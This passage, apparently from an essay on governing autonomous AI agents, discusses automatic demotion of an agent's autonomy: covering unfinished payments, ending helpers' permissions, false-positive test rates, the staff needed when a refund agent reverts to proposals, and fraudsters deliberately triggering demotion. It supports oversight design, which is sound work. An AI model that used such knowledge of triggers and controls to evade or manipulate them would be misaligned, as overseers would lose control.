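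The last measure is automatic return to a lower level. Bhardwaj's contracts already include reducing an agent's autonomy as a response, a step between rewording its instructions and handing the task to a person. Under Qin and colleagues' rule, software can narrow an agent's permissions immediately, but widening them again requires a signature.

A demotion has to cover work already under way. Payments with no confirmed outcome must stay on the ledger, and the permissions of any running helpers must end. A demotion can't recall an email that has already been sent. Tests can also demote good agents by mistake. If a monthly test wrongly fails a good agent 5 per cent of the time, the agent has about a 46 per cent chance of being demoted at least once in a year.

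The lower level also has to remain usable. If the refund agent goes back to proposing refunds, and an employee spends three minutes on each of its 100 daily requests, the retailer suddenly needs five hours of work a day from people who still know how to judge a claim. A company that no longer has those staff will be reluctant to let the demotion happen, and fraudsters who learn what triggers it could set it off deliberately to stop refunds.
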